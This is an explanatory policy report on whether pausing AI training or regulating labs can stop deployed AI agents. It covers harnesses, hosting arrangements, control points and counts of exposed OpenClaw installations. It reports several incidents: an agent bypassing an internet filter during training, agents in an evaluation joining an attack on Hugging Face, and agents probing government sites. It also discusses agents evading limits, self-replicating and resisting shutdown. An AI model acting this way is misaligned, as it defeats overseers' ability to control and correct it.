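# Whether regulating AI labs can control AI agents that are already deployed

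## What a deployed AI agent consists of and who runs it

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses a series of actions and carries them out with software tools, under limited human supervision. The model is usually a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. An agent can book a flight, for example, while a chatbot built on the same model can only explain how to book one. Many proposals for controlling AI would regulate the companies that build models, for example by pausing the training of stronger ones. Whether such a rule affects an agent that is already deployed depends on where the agent's parts run and who controls each of them.

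There is no agreed definition of an "agent", as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). By the workable test in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a system is an agent if a language model determines its actions, their order and their number while it runs. Two runs on the same task can therefore take different paths. Independence is also a matter of degree, and in the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues grade a system by the difficulty of its goals, the complexity of its surroundings, its ability to adapt and how far it gets without human help.

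### The parts of an agent

Suppose an assistant reads its user's mail and makes purchases. A colleague writes that the office has run out of printer toner, and the assistant has to order some.

The toner order starts with the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Training makes or changes a model, and inference is running it to get output. Both need compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them, but placing the toner order requires only inference. A moratorium stops the training of models above some limit, for a time or until conditions are met. Unless it also restricts inference, it still allows people to run finished models.

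Weights do nothing until a machine runs them, and whoever holds that machine can switch it off. *On the Loose*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter essay on agents that escape human control, points out that as long as the weights sit on a company's own computers, somebody can find the right computer and unplug it, though quicker methods exist. Some developers keep their weights private and offer a hosted model, which customers can reach only through a provider's servers. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so any number of machines may hold a copy.

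The harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes a loop in which the harness sends the model a prompt, carries out the action that comes back, records the result and calls the model again. When the agent buys toner, one call leads to opening the message, another to searching a shop, another to comparing cartridges, and so on until the payment. The harness also has to store what has happened so far, because a language model alone does not carry that from call to call. Some harnesses come from the labs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, while others, such as OpenClaw, are software that people install for themselves.

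A better harness can make an unchanged model much more capable. Gertler and colleagues collect several comparisons from coding and research tasks. GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the hard tasks in the CORE-Bench benchmark with a general-purpose harness and 21.5% with a purpose-built one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on fifty mobile-programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another. The second comparison did not hold computing effort equal, so extra computation may explain part of the gap, and the evidence comes mostly from coding. Still, none of these gains required retraining, so an agent can become more capable even if its model's weights are frozen.

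The harness can also restrict an agent through a sandbox and permission rules, which can fail separately. The sandbox limits what the agent's software can technically reach, such as the mail server and three shops. Permission rules determine which actions within those limits need a person's approval. An assistant in a working sandbox could still delete the whole mailbox if its permissions allow it. If the software escapes the sandbox, the approval rules no longer contain it.

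To buy toner, the assistant also needs credentials: access to the mailbox, a login at the shop and a payment card. A model can produce the instruction to pay, but no money moves until software with the right credentials carries it out. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system finally exercises. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes how tests of the model can therefore miss a weakness, since a model may do well on a benchmark while the harness around it holds credentials that are far too broad. The choice of tools also matters. IMDA contrasts an agent that can only read a database with one that can write to it, and notes that an agent with a computer and browser can do anything a person could do by clicking and typing.

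The outside services come last, here the mail company, the shop and the card issuer. Each can refuse to deal with the assistant but sees little of what it does. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observe in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a service knows only the outputs that concern it, while the company serving the agent generally has access to all of them. The shop receives an order for toner but not the message that prompted it, and may not know that software placed the order.

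### Developer, model provider and operator

A developer, or lab, is the organisation that trains a model. A model provider, often the developer, serves a model to others from its own or rented servers. The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and gives it its task and access. In the toner case, the operator is the user, or the user's employer if the employer set up the assistant.

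Shavit and colleagues divide the work differently, among a model developer, a "system deployer" and a user. Their example is a scheduling assistant that another company builds on OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI trains and serves the model, the other company writes the app, and a customer starts a session and says what to schedule. In their scheme, OpenAI and the app company share the role of deployer. Splitting that role helps with questions of control, because one company may be able to withhold the model while another can shut down the harness.

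### Four arrangements

The same mail-and-shopping assistant can run in at least four ways, which differ in who besides the operator can stop it. The operator can stop it in every case, as long as they still control it.

In arrangement A the lab runs the whole assistant on its own servers. The operator signs in through a browser, connects a mailbox and a card, and types instructions. Because the lab runs both the weights and the harness, it can halt a single order halfway, close one customer's account or withdraw the assistant from everyone. The operator can cancel the task or disconnect the mailbox. If the lab rents its data centre, the landlord can also shut the assistant down, though less selectively.

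In Arrangement B, the harness runs on the operator's own laptop or office server and calls a hosted model over the internet at every step. The model provider can halt the assistant by refusing those calls. But the operator still has the harness, its stored notes and the card details, and can resume by connecting the harness to another provider's model or an open-weight one. The replacement may work less well, since developers tune some models to particular harnesses. The provider can therefore be sure of stopping such an agent only while the operator has no substitute or does not look for one.

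In arrangement C, the operator runs an open-weight model on a machine rented from a hosting company. The developer receives no calls from the agent and cannot recall the copy of the model, but the host can shut down the machine or end the contract. Some hosts load an open-weight model themselves and sell access to it by the call. Such a host is the model provider, although it did not train the model, and the operator's harness may run elsewhere. If the host refuses service, the effect is the same as when a provider refuses in B, except that the operator can download the same weights and take them to another host.

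Arrangement D puts everything on the operator's own machine. No model provider or host takes part, so anyone else who wants to stop the model must get to the machine or compel the operator to act. The mail company can still close the mailbox and the card issuer can block the card, but the assistant would keep running even though it could no longer buy toner. Chan and colleagues treat C and D together as decentralised deployments, and point out that someone with bad intentions might choose them to avoid detection.

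Actual systems mix hosted and locally run models. Operators can send hard steps to a hosted model and easy ones to a small model on their own hardware, so a refusal by any one provider may not stop the agent.

### When no operator is in charge

Some agents have no operator, which is different from having an operator who isn't watching. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent autonomous only when no principal (a person or body on whose behalf it acts) retains the power to revoke or override its goals. By that test, a self-driving car is still a delegated agent if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives alone. Legal ownership does not settle whether an agent is autonomous, since an owner may have given up any working control.

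An agent can reach this state from any of the four arrangements, most simply through neglect. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers agents that keep running after their principals die. The mail assistant in A could keep ordering toner on its dead principal's card until the lab or the card issuer noticed, and in D it could run in a back office until somebody unplugged the computer. Operators can also give up control on purpose. The same paper describes agents that run on decentralised computing networks with their secret keys sealed in protected hardware, so that even the person who launched an agent cannot extract its keys or sign in its place.

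An agent might also be capable of autonomous replication, which means copying itself to new machines and keeping itself running without human help. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines its subject more broadly, as a persistent system that acquires and spends the resources it needs to keep running and requires no continuing human participation. Such an agent could pay for its own hosting without having escaped anyone's control.

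When an agent loses its operator, the other parties keep whatever control they had. In A the lab can still end the process, in B the provider can still refuse the calls, and in C the host can still turn off the machine. Hyperdimensional makes a similar distinction between a rogue agent, which acts without any human's approval, and a self-sovereign one, whose weights are not held in any single place where a human could shut it down. A lab can still stop a rogue agent that runs on the lab's own servers. D is the hard case because only the missing operator could turn the agent off, and others may not know where the machine is.

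### Control points, and three things "control" can mean

A control point is a place in the chain from model to action where someone can stop, limit or identify an agent. One action usually passes through several. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval before any purchase, the user could have refused to let the assistant make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues conclude that each party can blame another, and that the blame may land on one that could not reasonably have prevented the harm.

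In debates about agents, "control" can mean stopping an agent, limiting what it does, or finding out who is responsible for it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a set of checks, called Know Your Agent, to establish separately who stands behind an agent, what it may do, and who can pause it or revoke its authority.

Stopping an agent means ending the inference or the loop that drives it. Shavit and colleagues call the ability to turn an agent off a crude but critical backstop. It may not stop everything, because an agent can start other agents to do parts of its task. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had done this, so whoever turns it off can't be sure that no others are still running. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agent instance" for the model and its supporting software as set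 up for one particular user, with its own history and tools. A lab can stop one instance by closing the toner buyer's account, while withdrawing the model stops every customer's instance, including the harmless ones.

Limiting an agent leaves it running but restricts what it can do. A shop can revoke the assistant's access and block its network address, but *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) notes that neither step keeps the agent from going to a different service. Shavit and colleagues also raise the possibility that an agent barred from some action might get around the limit by emailing someone, which its rules allow, and persuading them to take the action instead. A mail assistant could do this because it is built to send email.

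Finding out who is responsible for an agent means connecting it to a person or company. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues call this identity binding and split it into verifying an identity and linking it to the agent or its actions. They compare it to a number plate, which connects a car to a driver. The link need not be public, since an intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action. Banks already verify their customers, so the card issuer probably knows who is behind the toner order, while a shop or forum may know only a pseudonym. Once the authorities have a name, they still have to order that person or company to stop the agent, which they can do only if the agent still has an operator.

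| Arrangement | Who can stop it, besides the operator | Who can limit it | Who may know the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lab's own servers | The lab | The lab; outside services | The lab; the card issuer |
| B: customer's harness, hosted model | The model provider, until the operator connects another model | The model provider; outside services | The model provider; the card issuer |
| C: open weights, rented host | The host, until the operator moves the weights elsewhere | The host; outside services | The host; the card issuer |
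| D: open weights, operator's machine | Only someone who can get to the machine | Outside services | Outside services that verify their customers |

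## The argument that a moratorium on building models misses agents already in use

Critics of pause proposals build on the difference between training a model and running one. Step by step, their argument is:

1. A moratorium restricts the training of new models.
2. Deployed agents run on models that developers have already trained.
3. The number of these agents, their abilities or the harm they cause can grow without new training.
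4. A moratorium gives nobody the duty or the means to stop them.
5. So a moratorium leaves deployed agents uncontrolled.

Both sides of the debate have published parts of this argument. Kapoor and Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, responded to the best-known call for a pause with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023). They objected that the signatories worried about speculative future systems and ignored harms from tools already in use. One example was a personal assistant that attackers could hijack to take harmful actions. But they were writing about present AI in general and did not set out the five steps above.

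People who want a halt accept several steps of this argument. "Restraining training is much easier than restraining inference," writes Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*. He and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In that proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, "governance must apply controls to both inference and training". Both sides therefore agree that a limit on training leaves inference unrestricted, but they disagree about how much that matters.

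### What the pause proposals restrict

The 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* fits the critics' description. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published it in March 2023. It asked all labs to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The letter also urged developers to make existing systems safer and more reliable. But the pause did not cover GPT-4 or anything people had built on it, so an agent already running on GPT-4 could have kept working throughout the six months.

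Later appeals have also focused on building AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a prohibition on "the development of superintelligence". In August 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Axios quoted his demand, "Stop building machines that humans cannot control", in *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026).

Scher and colleagues are far more precise about what would stop. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the total number of arithmetic operations in a run), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither for smaller runs. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight models above the limit. Nobody could lawfully train a new model on that scale, but anyone who already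 had the weights of these two could keep running them.

The agreement permits this because Scher and colleagues want to preserve "access to current, safe AI applications". Their inspectors would monitor large groups of chips partly to tell inference on existing models from the training of new ones. The agreement would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable, though Scher and colleagues want that restriction to be as narrow as possible. The restriction might cover a general method for making agents more capable, but it seems unlikely to cover a programmer who gives a mail assistant a better memory.

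The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is harder to classify because it combines a pause with a permanent ban and a new regulator. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the draft treaty, and a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. During the pause, which would last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (train further on a smaller scale) a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Both versions are in committee, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), considers them unlikely to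 pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

The activities the pause would prohibit do not include running a system that is already on the market. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The toner-buying assistant from the previous section could therefore keep running. If it used DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, its operator could apparently also keep fine-tuning it, because both models fall below 10^25 operations on the estimates above.

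The pause might even make some deployed agents harder to repair. A provider that discovers its model obeys instructions hidden in incoming emails could normally fine-tune the model to make it more resistant. The pause would forbid this for a covered system unless the final text makes an exception for repairs. The provider could still change the harness or withdraw the model.

The permanent parts of the bill, however, would prohibit deploying superintelligence as well as developing it. They would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Scher and colleagues point out that current models lie to their users. On a broad reading, then, the ban could apply to products now on sale, although legislators may intend something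 much narrower.

The department would also monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Its examples of these capabilities, subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, concern how systems behave in operation. The summary predates the bill's introduction, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the same monitoring role in the proposal as introduced. Although the bill's pause leaves released models running, the bill as a whole does not ignore them. It is unclear how the department would remove a capability from copies on private machines.

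In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also announced a bill to impose a moratorium on building new AI data centres. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presented the bill as a pause in the development of AI. Data centres run models as well as train them, so a ban on new ones would limit how many agents could eventually run at once, but it would not affect agents on existing machines.

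Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for something looser than a moratorium in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The news agency ANI reported that month that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Evaluators inside a lab could see how it uses its own agents, which is more than a limit on training would achieve, but they could not control a harness on a customer's laptop or a model that someone had downloaded.

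### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI went further with its own models than most of these proposals would require. In a report it published by 25 September 2026, the company said it would pause "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. This covers agents as well as the training of their successors.

News reports differ on why OpenAI paused training. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet address lookups and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

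The press described the measure mainly as a pause in training, but OpenAI's words, quoted above, could also cover agents that customers were running. OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on 3 September. If it had meant to cut off paying customers, it would probably have said so plainly. This suggests that the pause applied to OpenAI's internal work, though that is an inference from the coverage.

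OpenAI gave no end date for the pause. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. As far as press coverage shows, OpenAI had not announced an end to the pause by 7 October 2026.

The episode weakens the premise that a pause can only apply to training. A lab can pause training and stop its own agents in the same decision, and a legislator could borrow OpenAI's wording. But OpenAI's decision bound only OpenAI. If a statute used the same wording, someone would have to enforce it against other labs, model hosts and private operators, and it would disrupt the work of every customer who depended on a tool-using model.

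### How far a fixed model can improve

Good evidence supports the claim that agents can become more capable without new training. The comparisons that Gertler and colleagues collected show that changing the harness can multiply an unchanged model's score on coding and research tasks. A larger recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments where the player must work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of these environments.

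On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% with a second harness, called Provider Adapter. The second harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing context, the material a model has available at each step. In a long game, those features affect what information the model still has from its earlier moves. Both scores were for the same model, so the gap of 37.2 percentage points cannot be the result of a newer model.

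The comparison has several limits. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models because Provider Adapter relies on one company's own features. OpenAI may have trained Astra to work well with those features, in which case another model might gain much less. ARC-AGI-3 is also a set of puzzles with clear goals, and a better memory for moves in a game may do little for an agent that has to judge whether an invoice is genuine. A score of 99.9% is also so close to the maximum that the test can no longer measure how much a better harness would add.

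New models have also greatly raised scores on the same benchmark. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and Astra's comparable score in September was 62.7%. New models therefore raised the top score by about 62 points in roughly half a year, while changing the harness raised scores by 37. The two gains are not strictly comparable, because a point may be harder to gain near the top of the scale. Still, a moratorium in March would have prevented a very large improvement that no harness of the time had come close to delivering.

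Well before agents were common, researchers had tried to measure how much models could improve without retraining. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques such as tool use, better prompts and software that guides a model through a task. To compare them, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. This gain was more than fivefold for most of the techniques and more than twentyfold for some.

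Applied to the draft treaty, a fivefold gain has an awkward consequence. Take a model trained with exactly 10^24 FLOP, the most the treaty would allow. With a technique worth a factor of five, it would perform on the relevant task like a model trained with

5 × 10^24 FLOP,

which the treaty would prohibit. Nobody would have broken the limit. The sum should not be pushed far, because Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and a technique that helps with one kind of task may not help with another. Some of their techniques also involved fine-tuning, which the Sanders-Casar pause would forbid for covered systems. Even so, they concluded that such improvements would be hard to govern, since many different people can make them.

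Scher and colleagues warn that an innovation that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning would pose a major risk to their agreement, and might come with little notice. They see early signs of this in reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o-series, which perform better when they run for longer. Barnett argues that if dangerous performance requires a great deal of computing at inference time, it may be possible only on large clusters, which his scheme would monitor anyway. That answer works for gains from longer running time, but less well for gains from a better harness, which may not need a large cluster.

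The number of agents can also rise under a moratorium, because starting another one takes only inference. And the same agent can do more damage once its operator gives it access to more resources, such as a company credit card. The premise holds for abilities, numbers and access, though nobody has shown how long better harnesses would keep improving agents built on a frozen model.

### Why supporters would restrain training first

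The simplest reply to the critics is that a moratorium is meant mainly to prevent harm from models that do not exist yet. Its supporters do not claim that limiting training would end current fraud or stop today's assistants from misbehaving. Scher and colleagues say their main concern is superintelligence that permanently escapes human control. A moratorium that prevented this would not be a failure just because lesser harms continued.

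Barnett's reply goes deeper, because he accepts that inference is the harder problem and argues that this is exactly why governments should act on training. His reasoning starts from a difference in scale. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI. The finished model can then run on a cluster of only a few. If "a few" means eight, the ratio is between

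10,000 / 8 = 1,250 and 100,000 / 8 = 12,500.

To stop the training of such a model, a government has to find one very large installation. Large installations are fairly easy to track because most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. To stop people from running the model, the government would have to find every cluster that might hold a copy of the weights, and those clusters could be about a thousandth of the size or smaller.

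The difficulty of controlling a model after training strengthens the case. Barnett says a training run normally leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and no state could yet prove to its rivals that it had deleted them all. If the model were dangerous, governments would then have to monitor inference. They could look for forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons, or check that chips ran only approved models. Either way, they would have to extend their monitoring to small clusters. Barnett thinks this might be prohibitively difficult, and that it would be "far less costly to avoid training dangerous models at all".

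His regime therefore deliberately permits inference on today's models, partly because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. The other reason is political, since people who could keep the AI tools they already use would have less reason to oppose a halt. He would power down the chips only as a last resort, if states no longer trusted the monitoring, and he notes that this would destroy the economic benefits of inference.

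This is a good argument about what to do first, but it depends on existing models being safe enough to leave running. Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous model broadly, as one that could cause catastrophic harm itself, that could substantially help to develop another that would, or that someone could modify to do either. A permitted model might therefore have to be prohibited after its release, because people learned more about it or because a new harness made it much better at AI research. Barnett writes that labs are building models that "could soon be catastrophically dangerous", and he admits that nobody knows how to recognise the threshold in advance. He wants developers to report capabilities and incidents to governments, which would help with hosted models. But if thousands of people had already downloaded the dangerous model, the report would come too late to prevent harm.

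The numbers that support Barnett's case also lend some support to the critics. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs barred from training models could instead run 1,250 copies of an existing one, again assuming eight GPUs per copy, and each copy could serve many agents. Labs would have a commercial reason to use idle chips this way, so a moratorium might increase the number of agents in use, depending on demand. A government could prevent that by limiting inference too, but it would then lose the political advantage that Barnett wants to keep.

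Critics and supporters also have different harms in mind. Barnett considers future models that could copy themselves to new servers and resist attempts to shut them down. He holds that some of these might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm, and he is alarmed only by a model that could do both. A policy designed only against catastrophe does not directly help victims of fraud and break-ins, because it permits the models that harm them.

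### Rules on labs and rules on building

Much of the argument's apparent strength comes from equating regulation of the labs with a moratorium on building models. Besides building models, large labs serve them to customers, run complete agents on their own computers and test unreleased systems. A law can address any of these activities.

When Sen. Bernie Sanders announced his bill, he cited a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. His office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes more than 1,000 agents that reached the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its August 2026 investigation that the agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and that about 700 of some 1,200 had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Such an evaluation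 involves neither training a model nor releasing it to customers. A moratorium that banned only training would therefore have allowed it, but a rule about how labs contain the agents they run could have applied from the start.

The labs' own promises have mostly been limited to developing and releasing new models. The same press release quotes Meta as promising to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if a system exceeded what they could operate safely. It also quotes Anthropic as promising in 2023 to pause scaling or delay the deployment of new models. None of these promises, as quoted, commits a company to withdraw a model that customers already use. Anthropic has since loosened its promise, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

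Rules on labs could cover a large part of what critics describe as uncontrolled. A law can order a lab to stop the agents it runs and to refuse calls to its hosted models from other people's agents. Neither order would stop an agent that uses a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's machine. Distinguishing between building models and other activities doesn't help in that case, and regulators need to deal with the operator, the host or the services that the agent uses.

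Some legislators have focused on deployment instead. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, two other members of the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reported that it would have the US standards agency publish guidelines on how organisations can safely deploy agents. Unlike a binding pause on training, the bill addresses the right activity, deployment, but its guidelines would be voluntary.

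### The version of the argument that survives

The last step of the argument is too strong. The premises support, at most, the conclusion that a moratorium on training adds no new power to stop a deployed agent. Providers, hosts and outside services keep their existing powers over deployed agents, and a prosecutor can still pursue an operator who uses an agent to steal.

A moratorium on building models would still slow the improvement of agents already in use, because it would delay their upgrades to stronger models. An operator can often connect an agent's harness to a newer model by changing a few settings, and the results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest how much the agent might gain. A moratorium would not stop deployed agents from working or prevent improvements to their harnesses.

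How long the effect lasted would depend on how many countries took part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An American operator could then switch to that company's model if it was available for download or through a server abroad. This is a serious problem for a national pause like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, and is partly why the bill's sponsors also want the government to seek international agreements. The effect would last longer under a treaty that included both countries.

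The argument holds in a narrower form than the one at the start of this section. A rule that restricts only the training of new models gives nobody a new way to stop an agent that runs on a released model, and such agents can become more numerous and more capable while the rule is in force. Controlling them requires further measures that apply to inference, to operators or to the services that agents use. This objection applies to the 2023 letter, and to the draft treaty for as long as its supporters consider existing models safe. It also applies to the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, but not to the bill's permanent ban or its monitoring of systems in use. It is not a reason to reject a moratorium meant to prevent more dangerous models, and it does not show that regulating labs is useless, since labs run or serve many of the agents in question. Finding out how many agents are outside the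 labs' reach would require evidence beyond this argument.

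## How many agents are in use and why they are hard to trace

Nobody knows how many AI agents are in use. Most published totals count only the copies of one program that a scanner could reach over the public internet on a particular day. The best-documented case is OpenClaw, a free harness that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published under another name in November 2025. It runs on an operator's laptop or a rented server and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how its central component, the gateway, connects these apps to a language model. The operator chooses the model, which might be Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models or DeepSeek.

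OpenClaw also has a control panel, a web page for managing the assistant. Most of the counts are counts of these panels.

### How the scans work

Companies such as Censys send requests to internet addresses worldwide and record which programs respond. Each program listens for connections on a numbered port, usually 18789 for OpenClaw. Researchers call an OpenClaw instance exposed if its panel responds to a request from the public internet. Most of the panels that Censys reached still required a token, a kind of password, so an exposed instance is not necessarily open to any visitor.

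Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. The company searched for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", after two of the program's earlier names. Steinberger had renamed it OpenClaw the day before, so the search would have missed any page that already used the new name in its title.

SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organisations' security, found more in early February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives its count as 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses. That is

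40,214 / 28,663 ≈ 1.4 instances per address,

so the larger number is not a count of machines. The number of addresses isn't either, because several machines can share one.

Within days the total had more than tripled. On 12 February, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) described a sharp jump from counts that others had reported the same day. This may be partly because SecurityScorecard published a running total. Its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* refers readers to a dashboard that updates every 15 minutes, so two journalists could quote different numbers on one day. New installations could explain some of the jump, but so could a wider search.

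The next widely quoted figure, 63,070 on 31 March, comes from a blogger's search of Censys data, though it is often credited to Censys itself. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) sets out the full search, which counted machines that had answered a scan since 30 March and on which Censys had recognised OpenClaw from technical features of its responses. CyberDesserts compared the result with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% in six weeks.

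That conclusion is weak because the two counts it compares come from different companies and use different methods, as well as being from different dates. Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that Censys's own count rose from two panels on 11 January to 85,478 on 7 April. If the blogger's search, run a week before that April count, had measured the same thing, exposed instances would have risen by 36% in seven days. It seems more likely that the search left out some panels that Censys's researchers included.

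*ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way of classifying agents, repeats reports of about 500,000 internet-facing instances in late March. That is roughly eight times what CyberDesserts found at nearly the same time. The figure deserves less weight than the others because it is second-hand and differs so much from them.

The most recent total is lower again. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Censys had found more than 54,000 exposed panels. The overall totals in the Censys report are for July, but the article gives no separate date for the panel count. If this count is comparable with April's, the number of exposed panels fell by about 37%.

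| Date in 2026 | Total | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 instances | Censys, by page title |
| Early February | 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses | SecurityScorecard, as Infosecurity Magazine reported |
| 12 February | Over 135,000 instances | SecurityScorecard, as Constantinescu reported |
| Late March | About 500,000 instances | Second-hand, in *ASTELD* |
| 31 March | 63,070 instances | CyberDesserts, from Censys data |
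| 7 April | 85,478 panels | Censys, as Help Net Security reported |
| Probably July | Over 54,000 panels | Censys, as Sabin reported |

### What the counts leave out

An operator who closes port 18789 to outsiders disappears from these totals, but the agent keeps running with the same permissions. CyberDesserts makes this point about its own figure, and it also applies to every later drop in the count. Some operators may have removed OpenClaw, while others only hid the panel. Many operators also reach their assistant through a tunnel, a relay service that lets them connect from elsewhere without opening the machine to the internet. In January, Censys knew of no authoritative public figures for how many used one.

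Sources disagree about whether a new OpenClaw installation is visible from the internet by default. According to Censys, it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) and Constantinescu say it accepts them from any network. If Censys is right, the exposed instances belong to a minority of operators who changed a setting or made a mistake. If the other two sources are right, exposure would be more common, though a home router would normally still block connections from outside.

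A count of publicly reachable control panels can miss most of the installations in a group, as a small study by Modat, an internet-scanning company, shows. Modat found 1,487 machines that were announcing the assistant through mDNS, a protocol that devices use to advertise services to others on their network. On 28 January, only 88 of them (6%) had a control panel that anyone could reach from the internet. This ratio can't be used to scale up Censys's totals, because machines whose local announcements leak onto the internet are already unusual.

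A count of machines can also overstate the number of separate deployments. ARTEX is a harness for penetration testing (attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses), and criminals have used it for real attacks. Censys found 1,465 machines with exposed ARTEX consoles. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* explains that about 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting. That leaves roughly 815 that look like separate deployments. Censys still thought the worldwide total was probably higher, because the console does not need to be exposed to the internet.

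In November 2026 the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, announced daily scans for 15 agent frameworks built for attacks (*Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild*, 2026). It found about 4,200 exposed instances, according to Abdullahi's *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (2026). Daily scans will at least let researchers compare one month with another by the same method.

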